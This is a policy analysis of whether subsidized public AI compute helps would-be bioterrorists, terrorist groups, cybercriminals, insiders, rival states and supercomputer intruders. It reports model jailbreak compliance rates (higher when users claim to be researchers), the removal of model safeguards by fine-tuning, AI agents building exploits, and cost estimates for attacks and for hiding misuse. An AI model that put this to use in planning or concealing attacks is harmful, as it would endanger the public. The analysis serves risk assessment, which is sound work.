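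Neither side's examples settle the question. The Soviet factory had to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, but a lone attacker spreading a contagious virus wouldn't need to. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the models' advice was accurate but didn't test whether an untrained person could follow it. Making an explosive is also different from making a virus.

The Hong trial, which tested what people could do in practice, gives some support to each side. AI advice didn't lead more people to finish, as Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells with nobody to teach them, though the researchers had thought this would depend heavily on hands-on skill. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because people had to choose the right fragments, and a better model could supply that kind of knowledge.

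The dispute matters a lot for AI policy in general but hardly at all for public compute. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a novice needs teachers and years of practice, which GPU-hours don't provide. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a novice could already get enough help from a model that anyone could download in 2024.

### A trained scientist acting alone

A biologist with a doctorate may already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. What stops nearly all of them is that they don't want to start an epidemic. Righetti puts the number of people with doctorates in laboratory biology at about 150,000. He thinks about 20% of them could make a virus in a laboratory, and that about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. On those figures:

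150,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.009 attempts a year

That is about one attempt per century, and some attempts would fail or be stopped by the police. The estimate is uncertain because there are so few cases, but it shows why the number of capable people matters so much. In Righetti's scenario with AI coaching, the share of these biologists who could make a virus doubles to 40%, or 60,000 people. Among the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, the share rises from 1% to 11%, or 2.2 million people. Most of the newly capable people would therefore have less training than the biologists.

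Much less is known about how AI helps experts than about how it helps novices. No published trial seems to have tested trained biologists working with AI in a laboratory. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists at doctoral level wrote plans that scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully workable. Experts can recognize a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may gain more from AI than novices do.

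Compute constrains this scientist only in training models that design proteins or DNA, which an expert could use but which would be of little use to a novice. Retraining Evo 2 on human viruses cost about $760, which a salaried scientist can afford. Training a 3-billion-parameter protein model from scratch takes about 4,000 H100-hours, or $12,000 at the November price, which might put some people off. A public allocation would remove that expense, but it wouldn't provide missing experimental data or the laboratory work needed to test a design.

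### Terrorist groups

Terrorists mostly need a model that answers their questions. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested how often models do so in a pilot published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those on subjects such as avoiding detection. Two of the models, which third parties had modified to remove their safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

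The pilot measured what models would write, not whether terrorists could use it. It covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organization's list. Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more help. On the other hand, nobody tried to carry out the instructions, and the overall result includes answers to people who said they were doing research. The organization also lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI served as an assistant, though some of those attacks would presumably have happened without it.

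None of this takes much compute. The smallest models in the pilot had 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. Anyone can download the two versions without safeguards from public websites. A group that wants an unrestricted copy of a larger model can remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars or wait for somebody else to publish one.

A terrorist group would also take a serious risk by applying for a public allocation. Ouagrham-Gormley says that past weapons programs, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, paused work or moved equipment at the mere prospect of an inspection or police activity. A group that fears discovery this much is unlikely to send a government a named research proposal.

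### Cybercriminals and their agents

Hacking is different because AI agents can carry out the attack. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses a command, runs it and reads the result, using compute at every step. Attacking 100 companies with agents takes about 100 times as much compute as attacking one, whereas doing it with human hackers would take 100 times as much skilled labor.

Skilled labor used to be the main limit on some of these attacks. When a company publishes a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic says that scarce expertise limited this step more than any other, and that frontier models have largely removed that limit. Its Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

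Downloadable models can now do similar work. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six Firefox releases for $1,000 each, so together they cost roughly as much as 2,000 H100-hours. A criminal group can afford that, though a student probably can't.

#### Can more attempts make up for a weaker model?

Tests of Kimi K3 give a rough answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave the model ten attempts at the simulated network attack described earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and completed the whole attack once. The two best models completed it six and seven times in ten attempts each.

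Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Agents read far more than they write, so suppose 95% of the tokens were input. At Kimi K3's hosted prices, an attempt would cost:

95 × $3 + 5 × $15 = $360

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker would need 22 attempts, costing about $8,000 in total, for a 90% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9^22). The 10% figure comes from one success in only ten attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The simulated network also had no defenders, whereas a real company might notice the first few failures and block the rest.

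More attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Running Kimi K3 a hundred times on these tasks might achieve nothing.

A better model can save far more money than a subsidy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes a harder simulated network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). That is less than half the estimated price of one Kimi K3 attempt at the easier network.

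Criminals can't get that result just by buying access to the models, because AISI had turned off safeguards that public users face. Zorz also notes that the network had no human defenders and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But open-weight models trail closed models by six to seven months in hacking, so a downloadable model might match the result by about mid-2027. Attackers already have GLM-5.3, which is better than Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

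#### What attackers are using

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described real attacks of this kind in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets AI agents carry out hacking tasks. Developers originally made these tools to test companies' defenses, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or buy access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

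The NCSC says the tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and they exploit no new weaknesses. Their users don't need to train a model. An earlier NCSC assessment, covered in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, predicted that until 2027 only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive models, while everyone else would use existing ones. Anthropic expects the software attackers build around a model to increasingly set the most dangerous ones apart.

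Criminals are short of compute only in the sense that, like a business, they have to earn back what they spend on it. If an attempt costs $360 and works one time in ten, an attack is profitable when the victim would yield more than $3,600. At half the price, that threshold falls to $1,800. Cheaper compute would therefore increase the number of attacks and make smaller organizations worth attacking. But a gang that extorts $100,000 can use it to pay for over 270 more attempts without a subsidy.

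A public scheme rarely lowers the cost of compute for criminals, because they don't qualify for grants. It could still help them by funding a published model that is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, or by leaving its machines open to intruders.

### The researcher who already has an account

No published study seems to measure how often researchers misuse their allocations to build harmful AI. Insiders have mined cryptocurrency on research computers, so some will at least break the rules for money.

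The number of public AI compute users who would attempt a biological attack must be tiny. Suppose 100,000 people have accounts. Even if all of them were as skilled and as inclined to attack as Righetti's biologists, they would make about 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 170 years. In reality, most account holders have never worked in a laboratory. The free compute would also matter only if an attempt depended on it, and usually it wouldn't. Hacking for profit seems a more likely misuse, since it requires no laboratory and far more people are tempted by money than by mass murder.

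Small amounts of misuse would be hard to spot. The 50,000-hour NAIRR request described earlier averages 250 GPU-hours per training run, which is also about the most that removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards would take. One extra job of that size would look like another experiment or a student's repeat of a failed run.

But renting 250 hours would cost the student only about $740. If a student can spend about $1,000, as assumed earlier, the free chips change what this person can do only for jobs of more than about 340 H100-hours. The upper limit is however much they can divert without anyone noticing. If that is a tenth of the grant, the scheme matters for jobs of 340 to 5,000 hours.

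Some harmful jobs fall within that range. The student could train the 3-billion-parameter protein model with viruses included, which takes about 4,000 hours. The diverted compute would be worth about $15,000, roughly the price of 15 of Epoch AI's Firefox exploits. One percent of Britain's largest open-call grant is larger still, at 14,000 GPU-hours worth about $41,000, and a project of that size probably has several people with access.

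An insider who plans ahead has good reason to rent chips anyway, because investigators would quickly trace an attack launched from a university machine back to the university. The insider could prepare on the cluster and attack from somewhere else, but the job records would remain. The scheme is therefore most likely to help someone who acts on impulse, doesn't expect anyone to look, or needs a few thousand GPU-hours and can't pay for them.

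Counting GPU-hours is a poor way to catch someone misusing subsidized compute, because their jobs are no bigger than legitimate ones. Operators would learn more by checking which models and datasets a project loads. If a project on Latvian grammar starts training on viral proteins, staff can ask why, even if it has used few GPU-hours.

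## Which rival states are short of compute, and could public schemes help them?

A government could afford to buy the compute in almost any public grant, so free GPU-hours would help it only if it couldn't buy or rent the chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to try to put them in that position. China has less compute than its developers want, but so much already that a foreign public grant would make no noticeable difference. Russia, Iran and North Korea have much less, so a large grant could matter more to them. However, they would struggle to get one, and they can download strong Chinese models for free.

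### How much compute China has

The United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's total was probably a little under 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) Going by the figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), legal imports and domestic chips made up about 1.2 million of these. The paper's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

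Epoch AI estimated the smuggling in two ways. It added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The real number may be higher. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, published in December 2026, Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimated that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server,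 that is equivalent to roughly a million H100s, though some of the chips may have arrived in 2026.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

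Even 880,000 probably overstates what users get, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that Huawei's 910C chip performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### Does the shortage hold China back?

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

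Yet the final training run for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that nearly matched GPT-5, took the equivalent of only about 4 million H100-hours. All of China's chips together could do that much computing in a little over two hours. The shortage must therefore affect other work more, such as running experiments before a final run and serving millions of users. China's chips are also spread over many owners and sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data center.

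The gap between Chinese models and their competitors may soon widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Renting what China can't buy

The United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips to countries under a US arms embargo, including all four states. It has loosened its rules somewhat for China, publishing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in January 2026. One condition for selling Nvidia's H200 to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, is that the exports must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers.

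For years these controls applied to chips that crossed a border and mostly did not cover chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute these companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

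Rental and smuggling can also overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a US criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

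The November 2026 rule described earlier closes part of the rental gap by requiring a license once a data center supplies companies from embargoed countries with more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator can't escape it by splitting a customer's work between them. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

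The rule controls exports, so it seems to leave out chips that never leave the United States. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but it isn't law yet. A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A bill from two senators would require a yearly assessment of China's AI chips and computing capacity, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

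### How small a public grant looks beside this

A million GPU-hours is a large public grant. Spread over a year, it equals 114 H100s running nonstop.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Million-hour grants it would supply in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A grant of a million H100-hours | 114 | 1 |
| US licensing threshold for remote access | 750 | 7 |
| Sarvam AI's 18 million hours, spread over a year | 2,050 | 18 |
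| All of JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine | 24,000 | 210 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | 5,800 |
| Low estimate of China's remote rental | 670,000 | 5,900 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 7,700 |

The grant would increase China's compute by about 0.006%. By the catch-up formula used earlier, that would let Chinese developers train a given model less than half an hour sooner. Even if Europe gave China all of JUPITER, that would add less than 3% to the compute Huawei makes in a year.

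A single institute could gain much more than the country as a whole. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions there bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. If the chips were H100s, they would provide about 490,000 GPU-hours a year, or half of the grant. Such an institute would gain a lot from a foreign allocation, but it can evidently buy its own chips and use them without a foreign operator seeing its work.

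### Who is allowed to use a foreign public machine?

Most of the rules described earlier base eligibility on where applicants work rather than on their citizenship. A university in Beijing or Tehran therefore can't apply to NAIRR, EuroHPC or the British scheme on its own. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program is open to applicants worldwide, but the department's laboratories vet foreign nationals before giving them accounts.

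This leaves some indirect routes. A professor at a European university might also hold a post at a Chinese institute with military ties and run a few computing jobs for it. In a joint project, the foreign partner may not need an account, because the eligible partner can do the computing and share the results. Startup ownership is another weak point, because EuroHPC promises its Fast Lane grants within four working days, which leaves little time to find out who is behind a startup's investors.

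The November rule does little about any of this. A Chinese citizen employed in Munich doesn't count toward its threshold, because the customer is the German employer. A public cluster could also give a Chinese institute 6.5 million H100-hours in a year without passing the threshold, if it served no other customers from embargoed countries.

The documented cases of restricted institutions getting access to American chips mostly involve purchases, smuggling or commercial clouds. Shenzhen University, for example, used Amazon's cloud. These cases don't show how often researchers share accounts on public systems, because the investigators were tracing shipments and contracts. To find out, a funder would have to check its users' second affiliations and the jobs they ran.

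The amounts would be small even if such sharing were common. If 100 researchers each passed on 5,000 GPU-hours a year (a tenth of a large NAIRR request), the total would equal 57 H100s running all year. Skill may matter more than the hours, since a scientist who learns to run a 1,000-chip job can take that knowledge home. China already has many people who can do this, but Iran and North Korea presumably have very few.

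### The best free models come from China

Published models mostly spread capability from China to other countries, although the usual worry is that Western compute will strengthen a rival state. Some of the strongest downloadable models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese, and Western attackers, Russian criminals and Sarvam's customers in India can all use them. A Chinese agency would learn little from downloading Switzerland's Apertus.

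China's own subsidies may therefore do more to spread dangerous capabilities than any scheme in the countries that restrict chip sales to it. Besides the vouchers and city computing centers described earlier, China has a government-led program of regional data centers. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the country had 788 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025, including private machines. In 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 800,000 H100s, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate if smuggled chips are excluded.

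The discounts could matter to China's leading AI developers because they earn little. Epoch AI found that the top six together take in about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. At the November rental price, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would cost about $12 million, so a half-price voucher would save $6 million. If Moonshot or Z.ai spent such savings on more compute and published a better model two months sooner, attackers everywhere would also get it sooner.

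Outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened, since private investors might have paid the difference. But the resulting model would be the best one available to download, so even a slightly earlier release could add risk.

If chip controls slow China's developers, they also slow the arrival of new open-weight models in Iran, Russia and everywhere else. I think this effect is likely to be far larger than anything governments could achieve by checking the nationality of grant applicants. The delay would also hurt defenders, researchers and small companies that rely on the same free models.

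### Would a smaller state gain more?

China may be the wrong test, since a state with few chips gains proportionally more from the same grant. Countries other than the US and China received 18% of new AI compute, and most of that surely went to countries that can buy chips freely, rather than to Russia, Iran or North Korea. Poleg charted the training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that nearly all of it belongs to the US and China.

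**Russia** had a modest base before the invasion of Ukraine. In 2021, the internet company Yandex entered three supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking, with about 3,700 A100s in total, equal to around 1,200 H100s. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2026) finds that export controls have since reduced Russia's imports of critical goods considerably, and that China is by far the most important route around them. Russian customs recorded imports of 37,000 AMD and Intel processors in 2024, down from 537,000 the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. These figures are weak evidence about Russia's AI capacity, because local companies dispute them and they cover ordinary processors rather than AI chips. A million-hour grant would add about 10% to Yandex's 2021 machines, which would save three or four weeks by the catch-up formula.

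**Iran** seems to have started with much less compute. Its Simorgh supercomputer, unveiled in 2021, ran at 0.56 petaflops. About eight H100s could match that in the high-precision arithmetic that such ratings measure. Iran may have obtained many more chips since then. If it now had 114 H100s, a million-hour grant would double its compute for a year, which is worth five to eight months.

**North Korea** publishes almost nothing about its computers, so any estimate of its total compute would be a guess. It does have an unusual way to reach other people's computers, through remote work. US prosecutors have charged people with helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at American companies under false identities. If a startup with a public compute grant hired such a worker, the worker could get an approved account without the funder ever seeing their real name.

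The objection is right that the proportional gain would be large, but it may still produce nothing useful. A grant of a million H100-hours provides about a quarter of the compute that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. A state that used the grant for pretraining would probably get a worse model than it could have downloaded. Hackers working for Russia, Iran and North Korea were already using OpenAI's models by February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing their accounts.

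Running a downloaded model is a better use of the chips. The grant would run four copies of Kimi K3 on H100s for a year, which could help a small hacking unit. But the unit's prompts and targets would pass through a foreign government's computers, and few intelligence agencies would accept that.

Smuggling chips avoids the problem. The same 114 H100s fit in 15 servers and would cost about $3.5 million at the price the Chinese institutes paid. Any of the three governments could afford that, and the chips would keep working after the year was over.

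## Can outsiders hijack public research computers for AI?

Outsiders have repeatedly broken into research supercomputers, and some have used them to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder could instead alter or run an AI model. A small job would be easy to hide on a large machine, but a training run near the frontier would not. An intruder who copied an unreleased model or a hazardous dataset could do more damage than one who only stole computing time.

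### The European break-ins of 2020

In May 2020, attackers broke into supercomputers across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, reports nearly a dozen affected machines and data centers in Germany, Switzerland and the UK. Vumetric's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* (2020) names three systems at the Jülich center in Germany. In Edinburgh, the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, took it offline and replaced every password and login key, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reports that the Swiss center CSCS, where Apertus was later trained, closed its machines to outside users.

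The attackers moved from site to site with stolen login keys, files that let a user into a remote machine without a password. Davenport (2026) led the University of Bath's response and describes it in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*. The first warning arrived late on May 11 in an email with a weak subject line, and the spam filter later caught the team's own emails about the incident. Bath took its cluster offline on May 13 and restored it nine days later. Elsewhere, the break-ins disrupted COVID-19 simulations, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024).

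People still disagree about what the attackers wanted. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centers, warned in an alert that a group was targeting academic data centers to mine cryptocurrency. But in a public statement, EGI (2020) said only that mining software affected some of the machines. The University of Edinburgh said that reports of mining on ARCHER were wrong, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects that the mining may have been camouflage. He adds that nobody knows how the attackers took control of the machines, at least outside classified circles. Because the method and motive are both unknown, it's hard to rule out other uses of the stolen computing time.

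### Lengau and Fugaku

On May 25, 2026, users of Lengau, South Africa's flagship supercomputer, noticed that it was running badly. Staff restored its nodes to their original state, but the attackers got in again five days later, as MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026) reports. They installed mining software and probably took usernames, passwords and private keys. The operators expected the machine to stay offline until at least June 8. According to Mzekandaba's *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* (2026), the responsible minister later blamed weaknesses in the old system, parts of which the original suppliers no longer fully support.

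Lengau would have been a poor choice for AI. Its nine GPUs were Nvidia V100s, a 2017 model, and together were about as fast as one H100. The machine is mostly ordinary processors, which are much better suited to mining the cryptocurrency Monero. MyBroadband estimated that the processors could earn thousands of rand a day (roughly $100 or more), while the GPUs would earn only 51 rand (about $3).

The attack on Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, was more serious. Intruders got in through a public web page that showed the machine's operating status, and were inside its management network from November 10 to 13, 2026. RIKEN, the research institute that runs Fugaku, at first suspected a software flaw. On December 3 it said the intruders had instead exploited a combination of settings, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026).

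RIKEN and its contractor noticed suspicious traffic on November 12 and confirmed the intrusion the next afternoon. They shut Fugaku down about 12 hours later, as the news site 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) reports. Fugaku was still offline in early December.

The breach exposed the names and email addresses of up to 4,597 people. The intruders also collected 430 login credentials for other supercomputers and cloud services from users' folders, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). Investigators found signs that some of these credentials had been used to connect to outside systems, according to 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026). RIKEN says that users' research files may be affected but that it has found no specific evidence of leaked results.

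Up to 375 of the people affected were registered in the same login system as users of Rikyu, a new RIKEN machine for AI research with 1,600 Nvidia B200 chips. RIKEN has not said that the intruders got into Rikyu. It would have been far more useful to them for AI than Fugaku, which has no GPUs.

An outage at a research center doesn't always mean that somebody broke into its computers. In August 2026, Singapore's A*STAR research agency blocked remote connections on its scientific network after a security incident, which cut some researchers off from the national supercomputer. The supercomputer's operator, NSCC, had no indication that the machine itself was affected, according to its *Temporary blocking of SSH and RDP in Exanet till 7 August 2026* (2026).

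### Miners who already had accounts

Insiders have also used research machines to mine cryptocurrency. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine $8,000 to $10,000 in bitcoin. In 2018 Russian authorities detained engineers for trying to mine on a supercomputer at the nuclear weapons center in Sarov.

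The American researcher earned less than 7 cents from mining for every dollar of computing time. A thief who wanted to fine-tune a model would otherwise have to rent the chips, so the stolen time would be worth much closer to its full rental price. But mining produces money directly and requires no training data or knowledge of AI, which may be why thieves have preferred it.

No account of these break-ins mentions an intruder training or running an AI model. This is only limited evidence that none did, because mining is easier to recognize. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes a university where staff check whether computers are communicating with known mining servers, and outside organizations warn them about machines that are. An intruder's fine-tuning job need not contact any such server, and on an AI cluster it would resemble the work of hundreds of legitimate users.

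### Why research machines are exposed

A research supercomputer has to let in thousands of people from other institutions. Davenport explains that British researchers usually start on a university machine and move up to national ones, and that heavy users get accounts on as many machines as they can. One person's stolen keys may therefore open several supercomputers. An operator can't easily prevent this, because it can't see how users store their keys elsewhere or whether they protect them with a passphrase. Six years after the European break-ins, 233 of the 430 keys taken from Fugaku had no passphrase, so they would work for anyone who copied them.

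Old software is another weakness. Staff normally wait for running jobs to finish before updating a cluster, and Davenport says this wait can take a week or more. Bath's cluster ran a frozen version of its operating system, and the company that assembled the machine had gone out of business.

Centers can act much faster when they know about a flaw. On April 30, 2026, Norway's national computing provider, Sigma2, restricted access to its systems because of a Linux vulnerability, and it had patched three supercomputers by that evening, according to its *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026). The Institute of Science Tokyo suspended logins to its TSUBAME4 machine the same day and reopened them the next morning, according to its *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026). It later offered users compensation for disrupted jobs. Quick patching wouldn't have protected Fugaku, because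 the problem there was how staff had set up the systems.

Security also competes for money with electricity and access for outside researchers. Fugaku costs about 14 billion yen ($88 million) to run in the 2026 financial year, of which about 13 billion goes on power, utilities and other operations. RIKEN acknowledged that it spends little on security by comparison, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), summarizing reporting by Nikkei Asia. RIKEN had also been making Fugaku easier for outside researchers to use. On the day the breach became public, Kyoto University decided to require a second proof of identity for its own supercomputer, so that nobody could get in with just a key stolen from Fugaku.

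### What could an intruder do with the chips?

Consider a machine with 10,750 chips of the H100's generation, about the size of Switzerland's Alps. In one day it provides:

10,750 × 24 = 258,000 GPU-hours

The table compares this with several AI jobs. The last column assumes that an intruder secretly controls 1% of the machine, or about 108 chips.

| Job | GPU-hours | Share of the machine's time | Time needed with 1% of the chips |
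|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 270 million tokens | 80 | 0.03% of a day | 45 minutes |
| Remove the safeguards of Kimi K2.5 | Up to 250 | 0.1% of a day | Just over 2 hours |
| Train a 3-billion-parameter protein model, with viruses included | 4,000 | 1.6% of a day | 1.5 days |
| Use as much time as a large NAIRR request | 50,000 | 19% of a day | 19 days |
| Repeat the final training run of Kimi K2.5 | 4 million | 16 whole days | Over 4 years |
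| Repeat the training of Apertus 70B | 6 million | 23 whole days | Over 6 years |

The first two jobs could easily go unnoticed, because the records would list jobs run from a stolen account under an honest researcher's name. The researcher might eventually notice the missing hours, but by then the intruder could have copied the altered model and left.

A break-in like the one at Fugaku would give the intruder about three days of access. In that time, 1% of the machine would provide 7,700 GPU-hours, worth about $23,000 at the November H100 rental price. That would be enough for the protein model, or for removing Kimi K2.5's safeguards 30 times. Using every chip for three days would provide 774,000 GPU-hours, which is still less than a fifth of Kimi K2.5's final training run. It would also stop everyone else's work, so other users would complain within minutes.

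Large training runs have other requirements that are hard to meet in secret. Intruders would have to bring in and store the training data, which for Apertus was 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at 4 bytes per token. They also couldn't ask the center for help with network and storage faults, as the Apertus engineers could, and their training run would stop whenever staff restarted the machine.

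Running an existing model is probably a more tempting use. TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (October 2026) reported that AI agents had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies with about $5,000 worth of tokens. The same money would rent about 1,700 H100s for an hour, which is 0.7% of the computing the example machine provides in a day. If the machine's chips have 96 gigabytes of memory each, about 20 of them could hold a copy of Kimi K3. An intruder could run that copy without paying anyone or revealing their prompts to a hosting company.

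The stolen time still adds little for most attackers. Someone skilled enough to break into a national computing center can probably afford the $5,000 to rent the chips legally, which is less likely to attract the operator's attention. A state that can't buy chips might gain more, because 1% of the machine for a year is about 940,000 GPU-hours, close to the million-hour grant that could noticeably increase a small country's compute. But it would have to stay hidden for the whole year, and Fugaku's operators noticed the intruders within about two days.

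### Stealing weights and data instead

Copying a finished model can save a thief far more compute than hijacking the chips would provide, because the thief doesn't have to repeat the training. The parameters of Apertus 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Copying them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two minutes, whereas repeating the training would occupy the whole example machine for 23 days.

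Apertus is free to download, as models from public projects usually are. Someone who steals such a model before its release only gets it sooner, or perhaps gets an early version with weaker safeguards.

Some models on public machines stay private, such as the protein models that researchers retrained on Isambard-AI using viral proteins. But a thief with the right skills could train a similar model on rented chips, so stealing one would only save some work. I have found no report of anyone stealing unreleased weights from a public cluster.

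The danger would be greater if a government trained a frontier model on a public cluster and kept the weights private, as South Korea's planned frontier program might. Models hosted by private companies are also at risk. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed a breach that affected some customers' datasets and incomplete models, according to The Hacker News.

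Stolen hazardous data could be worse than stolen model weights or computing time, because an attacker can't always use compute to recreate the data. A biologist might store unpublished measurements of how mutations change a virus. If an attacker copied them, the laboratory couldn't cancel them like a stolen access key.

Thieves evidently see a market for research data. Security Magazine reports that an alleged hacker is asking hundreds of thousands of dollars for data said to come from a Chinese supercomputer. If the claim is true, the files may concern China's aircraft makers and its National University of Defense Technology. A cryptocurrency miner might need years to earn that much at the rate MyBroadband estimated for Lengau.

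A simple defense is to keep the most sensitive files off shared machines. Bath had a rule against storing sensitive data on its cluster before the 2020 attack. A funder could apply the same rule to hazardous biological data and unreleased models, even if it can't afford better security for the whole machine.

### Stolen commercial accounts

Commercial accounts are an easier target for criminals who want to use AI without paying. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted language models, a practice it named "LLMjacking". It calculated that one victim's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. At the November price, that would rent about 650 H100s around the clock, or 6% of the number in the example machine.

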